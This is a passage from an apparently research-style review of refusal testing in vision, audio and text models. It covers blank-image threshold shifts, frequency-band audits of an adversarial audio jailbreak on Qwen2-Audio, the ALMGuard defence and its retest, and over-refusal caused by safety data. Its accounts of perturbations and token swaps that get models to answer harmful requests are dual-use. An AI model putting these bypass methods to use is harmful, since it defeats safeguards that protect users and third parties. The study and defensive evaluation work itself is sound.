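Attaching the blank image changes Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the last input token. Adding the average change to that state on 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the same requests had the image attached lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the image acts close to the final decision, at least in that model.

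All of these images were irrelevant to the request. Harmful content in an image may affect the model through a different mechanism, so a band test has to include harmful images too.

### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that refusal depends mainly on the typed request, not the image. The blank-image researchers call this incorrect. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of requests. The earlier experiments kept only the 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten tested models refused as text. An image can hardly raise a refusal rate already above 90%, and requests that nearly every model refuses are probably far above the threshold for refusal.

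The earlier results show the same effect. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests and 6.1% of harmless ones when they were text only, and 95.6% and 15.3% when a blank image was attached. The formulas above give a threshold of 0.24 for text and −0.34 with the image, a shift of 0.58 towards refusal, compared with 0.73 in the newer experiment. The 0.58 figure is approximate because the judge used different instructions for harmful and harmless requests.

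The same model's text-only threshold was 0.24 in one experiment and −0.52 in the other. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Testers should therefore compare thresholds only across versions of the same requests.

The two sets of experiments also gave different results for photographs. In the earlier data, all ten models refused more harmless requests with an ordinary photograph than with a blank image. Gemma-4-31B, for example, refused 19.2% with a photograph and 4.9% with a blank image. The experimenters paired photographs and questions at random, so some of these refusals may have been replies that the picture didn't match the question. Still, refusal rates measured with a blank image don't always hold for ordinary photographs.

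A narrower version of the earlier conclusion has better support. About 88 neurons per model contributed to refusing harmful text. Switching them off reduced refusal of harmful text by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful photographs with a neutral question by 20 points. Switching off neurons identified using harmful images had no consistent effect. Refusal may therefore depend mainly on mechanisms the model uses for text, and an image may change how readily those mechanisms produce a refusal.

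### What a study of blurred images found

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) used blurred images in a study of refusal, *When Safety Overrides Vision*, but didn't measure how blur affects the refusal rate. They asked three models harmless questions about photographs, with either an ordinary instruction or a cautious one to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. On one set of questions, the cautious instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from 0% to 32%. Abstaining from a harmless question is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, and the study included no harmful requests.

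The paper used blur to check whether the models were still using the image when they abstained. It measured how much the score of the first word in each answer fell when the image was blurred. The scores remained sensitive to the blur even when the models abstained, so the paper concluded that the models could still see the answer but withheld it.

That conclusion goes further than the blur test supports, because the first word of an abstention can depend on the image even when the model can't answer the question correctly. Their other evidence is stronger on some questions than others. They suppressed the internal activity associated with abstaining in Qwen3-VL-8B. On general questions about photographs, abstention fell from 32% to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, correct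 answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30. Guessing would produce a similar split, so many of those abstentions may have been appropriate.

The blur, with a radius of 30 pixels, was also too strong to map frequencies. If the radius is the standard deviation of the blur, as in common image software, the blur halves the contrast of patterns that repeat every 160 pixels and weakens finer patterns more. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, little would remain above about four cycles across the image.

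### A test of refusal by frequency band

A full test needs two versions, because harm can be in the words or in the picture.

In the words version, the typed request is harmful or harmless and the picture is an unrelated photograph. Any harm is in the text, so altering the picture can't hide it, and a change in refusal must have another cause. This version shows whether altered images shift the threshold for refusal or disrupt refusal in general.

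In the picture version, every item has the same typed question, and only the picture makes the item harmful or harmless. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* used a suitable question, asking the model to list the steps of the activity shown. This version tests whether refusal training covers harmful images in each band, and the tester also needs to check whether the model recognizes what those images show. The tester can describe the picture in words for the text-only and blank-image inputs.

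| Input | Compare with | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | – | Using requests that the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers |
| Blank image | Text only | Blaming a frequency band for an effect that any image has |
| Clean image | Blank image | Blaming a filter for an effect of the original picture, or of moving harm from words to a picture |
| Filtered image | Clean image | Assuming that refusal survives when part of the spectrum is missing |
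| Clean image with noise of equal strength in each band | Clean image and the other bands | Mistaking a stronger change for a more sensitive band |

As in the recognition test, the tester should keep image size and position in the prompt fixed, and should save the images without lossy compression, which could remove the fine noise.

The filtered images can be prepared as in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025). Sui and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths to images with multiple-choice questions, and changed nothing else. Mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy while making its answers less reliable in other ways, so they separated the questions that the model had answered correctly before corruption from the rest. A refusal test can likewise separate the requests that the model refused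 when the image was clean. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption, which helps reveal differences between models. Choosing requests this way for a refusal test would exaggerate how often refusal fails in ordinary use.

Noise can also trigger refusals by itself. In *DUAL-Bench*, a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82% when the model had to describe images of harmful written instructions, although the writing stayed readable. Adding each band of noise to a plain grey image would reveal this effect. Grey works better than white because noise can't make white pixels brighter.

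The harmless requests must include borderline cases that the model sometimes refuses, because a set it never refuses can't show a drop in refusals. Suppose a model normally refuses 90% of harmful pictures and 5% of harmless ones, but refuses only 50% of the harmful pictures in some band. If only the threshold had moved, refusals of harmless pictures in that band would fall to about 0.2%. If they stay at 5%, the separation between harmful and harmless pictures has fallen from 2.93 to 1.64, and refusal training may not cover the band. With 300 harmless pictures, the model would refuse about 1 picture in the first case and 15 in the second.

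### Checking the judge and comparing the same requests

A judge that detects harmful answers can't measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that a refusal of a harmless request is safe content, so a harm classifier labels it safe. Calculating $d'$ and $c$ requires one judge that labels refusals the same way on both request sets. A separate judge should check whether the answers to harmful requests are harmful, because a model can answer without giving dangerous help.

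Searching for stock phrases is a poor way to detect refusals when an image is attached. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that switching off text-safety neurons in Gemma-4-31B lowered refusals on one test by 23.5 points when measured by a phrase search, but by only 2 points when measured by a judge model. Much of the drop in the phrase search came from changes in how the model worded its refusals.

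Filtering can also leave a picture that the model can't make out, and "not visible" or "unclear" is then a reasonable reply. Gupta and Chakraborty counted both phrases as abstentions. A judge that counted them as refusals would report high refusal in the bands where the model can't see the content. The judge should give these replies their own label, and a person should check a sample of its labels from every band.

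The tester should run each request with every input, so that the model's answers to the same request can be compared. Suppose a model refuses 150 of 300 harmful requests with the clean image. In one band, it refuses 20 more but answers 10 that it had refused, for a total of 160, an increase of 3.3 points. The margin of error is 8 points if the two totals are treated as separate samples, and 3.6 if the answers are paired by request. The increase is within both margins, but the paired test could detect a change less than half as large.

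To get intervals for $c$ and $d'$, the tester can resample the requests with replacement many times, keeping all the answers to a request together, and recalculate both numbers each time. Eight independent comparisons at the 95% level have about a one in three chance of at least one false positive, so the intervals should be wider when there are many bands. Repeating the clean-image run also helps, because a shift no larger than the difference between two identical runs isn't evidence of an effect.

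No published study appears to have run this full design. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* comes closest. It tests harmful and harmless requests with no image, a blank image, an ordinary image and pure noise. It doesn't test filtered images or noise separated by frequency band, and it reports results for its neutral question only with harmful photographs and images of harmful text. The blank-image experiments have better request sets for measuring the threshold, but they don't test filtering or noise.

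## Testing whether one frequency band is responsible: the case of audio

Sound has a natural frequency scale, so a tester can remove one range of frequencies from a recording and leave the rest unchanged. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this to run the closest test so far of whether one band is responsible for a safety failure. They studied an adversarial perturbation of speech, a small added sound that makes Qwen2-Audio answer spoken requests it would otherwise refuse. Their controls show that their most striking result, which points to the highest frequencies, doesn't establish where the failure is.

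### Removing one band at a time

The researchers had a speech generator read out 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. The attack success rate was 0.8% for the plain recordings and 76.7% with the perturbation.

They divided the perturbation's spectrum, from 0 to 8,000 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), into eight bands on the mel scale, which makes bands wider at higher pitches. In the removal test, they took one band out of the perturbation and added the rest to the unaltered speech. In the keep-only test, they kept one band and discarded the other seven. If $S$ is the attack success rate, the two tests give these numbers for band $b$:

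$$I^{+}(b) = S(\text{all bands}) - S(\text{all but } b), \qquad I^{-}(b) = S(\text{all bands}) - S(\text{only } b)$$

A large $I^{+}$ means that the perturbation needs the band (necessity). A small $I^{-}$ means that the band is enough by itself (sufficiency).

| Band removed (Hz) | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 | 8.9% | 17% |
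| 764–1,117 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 | 24.2% | 5% |

Removing the top band cut success from 76.7% to 5.4%. On its own, this result might suggest that the model's weakness lies above 5,600 Hz.

The other rows already make it doubtful that one band is responsible, because removing any band cut success to 29% or less. When only one band was kept, success never exceeded 2%. On a subset of 50 requests, keeping six bands gave 8% success, seven gave 28% and all eight gave 80%. The perturbation seems to work only as a whole, so nearly any band will look necessary when it is removed.

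### Why the band with the most energy looks decisive

If the eight bands are ranked by energy and again by how much their removal reduced success, the two rankings differ only in two swaps between neighbours. Four bands are therefore one place out, and with $d$ as the difference in rank, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.95$$

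So energy alone predicts the ranking almost perfectly. The top band has the most energy partly because it is the widest, at about 2,400 Hz compared with 344 Hz for the lowest band.

Removing one frequency band at a time can make a band look decisive just because it holds more energy than the others. Suppose a perturbation has 100 units of energy, split into four bands of 10, 10, 20 and 60. It works on a request if it has enough total energy, regardless of frequency, and ten requests need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units. The full perturbation works on all ten. Removing a 10-unit band leaves nine successes, removing the 20-unit band leaves eight, and removing the 60-unit band leaves four.

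If the tester divides the same spectrum into five bands with 20 units of energy each, removing any one band leaves 80 units and eight successes, so no band stands out. If removing one of the five had left only three successes, the amount of energy removed couldn't have explained the difference, and the tester would have some evidence that success depends on the frequencies in that band.

Chen and colleagues made the same change to their bands. With eight bands of equal energy, removing any one left a success rate between 7% and 16%. With eight bands of equal width, it left 30% or less. The spread in the equal-energy test is larger than sampling error, so the bands may not matter equally, but every one of them looks important. (A different judge model, Llama 3 8B, scored these tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

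Removing a random continuous stretch of half the mel-spaced bins left an average success rate of 1.5% on 50 requests, so success can fall to nearly zero even when the band is chosen at random. However, this random removal is a weak control for removing the top band because it takes out four times as many bins.

Repeating the attack wouldn't remove the energy problem either. On 20 requests, the researchers made the perturbation three times from different random starting points, and the top band had the most energy for every request. The ranking of the bands can therefore stay the same across repeats because the energy profile does.

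### Controls that match the energy

For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues removed frequency bins scattered at random across the spectrum, matching each band's number of bins and total energy. They drew 20 random sets per band and tested all 520 requests. Removing a continuous band reduced success more than scattered removal in every case. The difference was largest for the lower bands and narrowed towards the highest, where both kinds of removal left success near zero.

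Removing the same energy from scattered frequencies did nearly as much damage as removing the top band, so this result doesn't support the idea that the top band is special. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because success could not have fallen much further. In the lower bands, the control shows that the arrangement of the removed frequencies matters. To separate the effect of arrangement from that of location, a tester would need to compare continuous bands of equal energy at many positions.

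A finer test used 16 bands of roughly equal energy. Removing the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz reduced the success rate to 10%, the largest drop of the 16. That band held 6.5% of the energy, slightly more than any other. It may matter, but this test doesn't establish that, because the researchers had no matched random bands to show how large the biggest of 16 drops would be by chance.

For each band, they also turned down the whole perturbation until it lost as much energy as that band contained. Success stayed between 75% and 79%. Turning a sound down changes it much less than deleting part of it does, so this result does not establish that only the frequency of the lost energy matters, and not the amount.

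A perturbation with two components of size 4 and 3 has an energy of 25. Deleting the second component reduces the energy to 16 and moves the perturbation a distance of 3. Multiplying both components by 0.8 also reduces the energy to 16, but moves the perturbation by only 1. For the top band in the audit, deletion moved the perturbation by 49% of its size, while scaling the whole perturbation down to the same energy moved it by 13%.

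Unlike the invented perturbation, the real one therefore doesn't fail simply because it lacks energy. A band's energy still matters because it determines how far deleting the band moves the perturbation from the form that worked. Scattered removal is the better control because it matches both the energy and this distance.

### Judge errors and a second model

One of the researchers labelled 220 answers without knowing which condition they came from. Of the 120 answers to recordings with the full perturbation, the judge wrongly marked 2 of 21 failed attacks as successes (9.5%) and missed 13 of 99 successful ones (13.1%). If $s$ is the success rate the judge reports, $f$ its false-positive rate and $m$ its miss rate, the corrected success rate is

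$$\frac{s - f}{1 - f - m} = \frac{0.767 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095 - 0.131} \approx 0.87$$

Allowing for the small sample, the range is roughly 83% to 95%.

The same correction gives an impossible −5% for recordings without the top band, so the judge must make fewer false positives on those recordings, but nobody measured how many. The fall in success rate from 76.7% to 5.4% is far too large for judge error to explain. Removing any one of the upper bands left a success rate between 5% and 11%, and the differences within that range could be due to judge error. On 50 requests, switching to a stricter judge, GPT-5.6-sol, lowered the measured success rate of the full perturbation from 76% to 64% but did not change the order of the bands.

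An attempt to replicate the result on another model, LLaMA-Omni, failed for a different reason. That model gave harmful answers to 41% of the plain recordings, and the perturbation raised this only to 61%. With so small an increase, removing a band could hardly show a clear effect, and the confidence interval for every band included zero. The test therefore provides no evidence for or against a special band in that model.

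Three other sets of requests gave the same broad ranking on Qwen2-Audio. For two of them, the researchers selected the 50 requests with the strongest band effects, so only the third, with 70 requests, is a fair check. The same energy profile could also produce the ranking in that third set.

### ALMGuard and the choice of frequency bins

Defenders also choose which frequencies to alter. ALMGuard, a defence by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), adds the same signal to every recording's mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 128 frequency bins over time. The signal is meant to push the model towards refusing attacks. The researchers trained it on 50 recordings and three kinds of attack, with one stock refusal as the target answer.

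To protect ordinary speech, they placed the signal only in selected bins. For each bin $f$, they measured how sensitive the loss for giving the refusal was to small changes ($g^s_f$), and how sensitive the loss for transcribing speech was ($g^a_f$). They then kept the 48 bins with the highest score:

$$s_f = \frac{g^s_f}{g^a_f + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Because the score is a ratio, the highest-scoring bin isn't necessarily the one that matters most for safety. A bin with sensitivities of 2 for refusal and 1 for transcription scores about 2, while a bin with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores about 5, although it has a quarter of the effect on refusal.

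The researchers' comparison on Qwen2-Audio fits this reading. The average success rate of three attacks fell from 70.7% to 14.4% with the signal in all 128 bins, and to 16.6% with it in only the 48 selected bins. The selection made a much bigger difference to transcription, where the word error rate was 6.85% with no defence, 26.85% with all the bins and 8.70% with the selected ones. Selecting bins therefore mainly preserves the model's usefulness, and the comparison doesn't show that safety depends on those frequencies.

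Across four models and six attacks, ALMGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. It worked best against attacks that alter the sound. For one of these, AdvWave, the average success rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%, which matches the paper's headline figure. For persuasive requests read aloud, the rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. All these figures come from single runs.

Chen and colleagues tested ALMGuard's selected bins differently, by suppressing those frequencies in the attacker's perturbation. This removed about 10% of the perturbation's energy and reduced the attack success rate to 15%. Suppressing each of twenty random selections with the same bandwidth and energy left success rates between 15.0% and 18.7%, so the selected bins were not clearly better than random ones for weakening the attack.

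But ALMGuard adds a protective signal to the bins, and the attack need not depend on the bins where that signal works well. A direct test would train protective signals on random sets of 48 bins and compare attack success and word error. The ALMGuard paper compares its selection with more or fewer bins, but not with random sets of the same size.

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later retested the ALMGuard defence on three other benchmarks and found that it didn't reduce unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio. The rates of unsafe answers rose from 12.6% to 13.1%, from 16.7% to 22.7% and from 42.5% to 43.6%, while over-refusal rose by 12 percentage points. Those benchmarks included attacks through wording and multi-speaker dialogue, which ALMGuard wasn't mainly designed to stop. The original evaluation measured transcription and answer quality, so it could have missed the extra refusals.

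ALMGuard isn't the only defense that makes models refuse more harmless requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a common test of ten open models, in which refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7% with an input filter and to 46.1% with a defensive prompt. A tester should check whether a protective signal has merely lowered the refusal threshold.

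### Rules for a claim about one band

1. Report every band's width and energy, and check whether energy alone predicts the ranking. As with noise in images, compare bands at equal strength.
2. Divide the spectrum in several ways, including equal widths, equal energies and finer bands. A weakness at a particular frequency should appear in whichever band contains that frequency.
3. Compare the band with continuous bands of the same energy at random positions, and with scattered bins of the same number and energy. The first control tests location, and the second tests whether removing neighbouring frequencies together matters.
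4. Run both removal and keep-only tests. If either leaves every result near zero, weaken the band in steps instead of deleting it. In the audit, reductions of 3, 6 and 12 decibels (to about a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the energy) had steadily larger effects.
5. Repeat the test on another model that refuses the plain requests but answers many of the attacked ones. Use the same judge throughout.

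### A perturbation's spectrum and the coverage of refusal training

Even a test that followed all these rules would provide evidence only about the perturbation, not about whether refusal training covers changes to the request itself, because the audit left the spoken request unaltered. A model could refuse harmful speech in every frequency band and still fail when an attacker adds an optimised sound. Adding filtered speech to the safety data might do nothing for that model, but it might fix one that resists the sound and answers harmful requests that arrive over a poor telephone line.

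Two studies of models' internal activity help explain why the two questions can have different answers. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activity that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests. They removed this direction from one layer at a time and measured how much each removal reduced the model's tendency to refuse in its first word.

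In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction in the middle of the language model lowered this score by 7.10, from 6.85. Removing the equivalent direction where sound enters the language model lowered it by 0.013. A direction found using only text had 99% as much effect on speech. Using more natural harmless requests for comparison reduced the main effect to 1.79. Still, refusal of speech appears to rely heavily on what the model learned from text. Filtered speech may therefore get the same refusals as long as the encoder passes on its meaning, though the study didn't test filtering.

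Liao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six audio models. In the middle and later layers, the classifiers could distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, even though the models showed almost no tendency to refuse. The researchers concluded that the models represented the risk internally but did not act on it.

That may be right, but a classifier can also learn to recognise the attack's sound, so it can't replace a recognition test. In the audit, a classifier given only the mel spectrogram separated attacked recordings from harmlessly degraded ones almost perfectly.

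Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, came closer to measuring coverage. They presented openly harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Models refused spoken requests about as often as written ones. This result is encouraging for ordinary variation in sound, but the researchers didn't sort the variations by frequency.

The band test for images would also work for speech if the tester filtered the recordings directly, without adding adversarial sound, and used transcription to test recognition. Removing some bands should make speech harder to understand than removing others. Traditional telephone lines carry little above about 3,400 Hz and people still understand each other, so removing the audit's top band should leave most words clear. If the model refused less often with that band removed, the cause would probably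 be a gap in what safety fine-tuning covers.

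## Testing text, which has no natural frequency scale

A tester can filter a photograph or a recording into frequency bands because both consist of numbers whose size and order mean something. A pixel of brightness 7 lies between 6 and 8, and the average of two neighbouring pixels is another possible pixel. Words have no such scale, so no word lies halfway between "knife" and "recipe", and averaging the words of a sentence doesn't produce a blurrier sentence. The closest substitute for frequency in text is how sensitive the model's output is to changing one word. That sensitivity is a property of the model's rule, not of the request, so it supports some predictions about refusal training but doesn't give a tester a set of bands to test one by one.

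### Three meanings of frequency in text

The Fourier transform of a text's token numbers would mean nothing, because the vocabulary assigns those numbers arbitrarily. If "cat", "dog" and "owl" are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the text "cat dog owl dog" becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, which rises and falls once, so all its variation is at one cycle per text. If "owl" were 2 and "dog" were 3, the same text would become 1, 3, 2, 3, and 82% of its variation would be at two cycles.

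Models convert each token number into a list of learned values called an embedding, and a Fourier transform of embeddings is less arbitrary than one of token numbers. But every model has its own embeddings, so the same sentence has a different spectrum in each. Filtering the embeddings also produces values that usually match no sequence of words. A researcher can feed such values into an open-weight model, but a user can't enter them by typing.

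In linguistics, a word's frequency is how often it occurs in a body of text. This measures data density, which matters for coverage but is unrelated to how fast a signal changes. The two senses of frequency are easy to confuse because a rare word is called "low-frequency", while the fine detail that might be rare in a safety dataset is high-frequency in the spectral sense.

Function frequency, measured as sensitivity, is the only one of the three with a developed theory for text.

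### Average sensitivity for four features

Suppose four yes/no features describe a request: whether it names a weapon, asks for instructions, mentions a victim and asks for secrecy. A refusal rule $f$ gives a decision for each of the 16 combinations. Its sensitivity at a combination $x$ is the number of features that would reverse the decision if they changed one at a time. Averaging over all combinations of $n$ features gives

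$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with feature $i$ changed, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they don't.

| Rule: refuse if | Sensitivity at each combination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 everywhere | 0 |
| Any feature is present | 4 with no features, 1 with exactly one, 0 for the other 11 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
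| All four are present | 4 with all four, 1 with exactly three, 0 for the other 11 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| The request names a weapon | 1 everywhere | 1 |
| An odd number are present (parity) | 4 everywhere | 4 |

The "any" rule refuses 15 of the 16 combinations and the "all" rule refuses one, yet they have the same score. A preference for low sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself favour over-refusal or harmful compliance.

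The link with waves is exact for yes/no features. If $f$ is +1 for refusing and −1 for answering, it is a weighted sum of parities, each over a different subset $S$ of the features. With $c_S$ as the weights,

$$s(f) = \sum_S |S|\, c_S^2$$

The subset size, $|S|$, replaces the number of cycles. For the "any" rule, the squared weight is 49/64 on the empty subset, the constant part, and 1/64 on each of the other 15. The average sensitivity is then $(4 \times 1 + 6 \times 2 + 4 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/64 = 0.5$, as in the table.

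### Which functions transformers learn easily

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. They gave both kinds of network random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. A function picked at random from all possible ones would have an average sensitivity of about 10, because flipping any one of the 20 bits would change the output half the time. The transformers' functions were mostly far less sensitive than that, and less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

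They then trained the networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, which resembles learning slow waves before fast ones. Once the networks had fitted every label, the transformers were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Transformers and LSTMs differed most sharply on parity. Transformers struggled to learn the parity of all 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of 40. They learned the parity of four of the 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of 4, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. The LSTMs learned the full parity but barely beat chance on the four-bit version. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the four-bit result.

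The evidence from real text is weaker. On two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, sensitivity again rose during training, but the transformers didn't end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) gave a theoretical explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They proved that for long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights ruins the fit. They describe this as an analogue of spectral bias. They also warn that the result doesn't settle how well transformers generalize in practice, since the least sensitive rule isn't always the right one.

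*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the theory to predict that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input. Parity on 100 bits has a sensitivity of 100. Majority, which asks whether most bits are 1, has a sensitivity of only about 8 at that length, and a rule that depends on $k$ bits has a sensitivity of at most $k$. The theory covers only yes/no inputs in which every combination is equally likely. Requests don't meet these conditions, since most combinations of words never occur.

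A rule with low average sensitivity may still be hard for a transformer to learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, when inputs are long enough, almost every setting of a transformer's weights has at least one input for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. The paper predicts that transformers effectively can't learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first bit, because changing that bit always changes the output. But FIRST has an average sensitivity of just 1, and the 2022 transformers learned single-bit rules almost perfectly on strings of up to 700 bits. Both results could be right if the difficulty appears only with longer strings. If so, a refusal rule that depends on one word might be less reliable in a very long prompt than its sensitivity suggests.

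### Refusal training on an artificial language

None of those experiments involved refusal. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal training in a transformer with about 3 million weights and an artificial language. Each request combined two task tokens, which stood for operations such as "design", with 15 to 25 text tokens, for objects such as a bicycle or a bomb. Only the combination made a request unsafe. Refusal training taught the model to output a null token for unsafe requests and carry out the operations for safe ones.

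The researchers measured how much the model's strongest output score changed when they slightly changed the input's embeddings. After refusal training, the score changed less around unsafe requests and more around safe ones. They attribute the drop around unsafe requests to the training answers, which hardly vary for those requests.

The researchers also left two of the 12 task tokens out of refusal training. Each performed exactly the same operation as a token in the training set, much as a request in Kannada can mean the same as one in English. The models gave the null answer to between 99.6% and 100% of the unsafe requests that training covered. When a request contained one of the omitted tokens, the models carried out the operations with 92.3% to 100% accuracy. This reproduces mismatched generalization in a setting where the researchers knew everything in the training data.

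The size of the effect is less certain than those figures suggest. The same models scored 5.0% to 72.8% for carrying out the covered unsafe requests. For every model, this score and the null score add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same outputs. Comparing only the scores for carrying out requests is safer. The missing tokens raised that score from 5.0% to 98.5% for the model that started lowest, and from 72.8% to 100% for the one that started highest.

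Replacing a single token covered by safety fine-tuning with an uncovered token of the same meaning was enough to get past refusal. Measuring the effect of tiny changes did not reveal this, because it tests only the immediate surroundings of each request. Tests should therefore swap whole words rather than rely on gradients. Jain and colleagues found a similar internal separation of safe and unsafe requests in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, but they ran the missing-token experiment only on the small model.

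### How varied safety data are

Refusals repeat themselves, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured by how much. They compared three safety datasets with general instruction data, using about 100,000 answers from each. One measure was token entropy,

$$H_1 = -\sum_w p(w) \log_2 p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of all tokens that are $w$. An entropy of 12 is what a writer would produce by choosing evenly among 4,096 tokens, and an entropy of 9 corresponds to 512. The other measure, two-word diversity, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number.

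| Dataset | Entropy, answers only | Two-word diversity, answers only | Entropy, with requests | Two-word diversity, with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 | 9.41 | 0.066 |
| Tülu 3 safety data | 10.05 | 0.103 | 11.22 | 0.218 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 | 12.30 | 0.177 |
| General instructions | 12.05 | 0.205 | 12.18 | 0.338 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that safety data has lower entropy than general data (9.18 against 12.05) and lower two-word diversity (0.048 against 0.205). They present 9.18 and 0.048 as averages for safety data, but both figures are for WildJailbreak alone. The averages for the three safety datasets are about 10.1 and 0.10, which are still clearly below the general data.

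The shortage of variety is mainly in the answers. With requests included, WildGuardMix has slightly higher entropy than the general data. Coverage depends on the requests, so a developer who measures only the answers could misjudge it. Neither measure captures meaning, so a thousand differently worded requests about the same poison would score well but cover very little.

Liu and colleagues argue that repetitive refusals cause over-refusal. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. False refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with a 40% share and 97% with only safety data. The 63% is oddly high for a model fine-tuned without safety data, and the paper defines the score as a "precision", so the trend is more believable than the percentages themselves. The experiment also changed the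 amount of safety data but not its variety, so it doesn't test whether repetition causes over-refusal.

In a more informative experiment, they added a term to the training loss that affects how the model's internal activity spreads out, without adding any training examples. The model's score for handling XSTest prompts correctly rose from 0.51 to 0.86. It isn't clear why this worked, because the paper says the term discourages activity that varies along only a few directions, but the formula rewards such activity. Still, the result suggests that training examples alone don't determine over-refusal.

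### Harmless cues that trigger refusal

A harmful request also contains harmless content. If a model learns to refuse a request for how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents, it may also come to associate the words "office", "cabinet" and "documents" with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) calls such cues refusal triggers.

They tested the idea by having GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet request became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned request with three levels of change: rewording it, dropping one element, or dropping any number of elements. The table gives the share of requests that a Llama 3 model without built-in refusals refused before and after refusal training.

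| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on harmful requests only | Trained on harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned version of a training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Rewording requests made almost no difference to refusals, so the model wasn't just matching phrases. Removing content from requests did reduce refusals, at least when training included harmless requests. The learned rule therefore seems to cover a broad area around each harmful request and weaken with distance from it.

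Xue and colleagues then changed the harmless part of the training data. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the model refused 95.8% of school maths problems and 57.2% of everyday chat requests. With 248 harmless examples built from the triggers instead, those rates fell to 1.0% and 21.1%, but attack success on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model still over-refused, since it had refused only 5% of the chat requests before refusal training. All these rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which can miscount.

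The harmless examples had to be close to the harmful ones. The model refused 54.6% of the chat requests when the researchers built the harmless examples from versions with one element dropped, and 60.3% when they used versions with any number of elements dropped.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in three models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. During training, refusals rose together for toxic prompts and for harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The kernel, which measures how much training on one prompt changes the answer to another, was high between the two groups and stayed roughly constant.

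They then added a stage before refusal training that pushed apart the model's internal features for toxic prompts and lookalikes. This reduced over-refusal, and the models still refused toxic prompts. XSTest was one of the five over-refusal benchmarks, but it also supplied the 250 lookalikes for the new stage, so only the other four test the method on new prompts.

### A coarse rule or narrow data?

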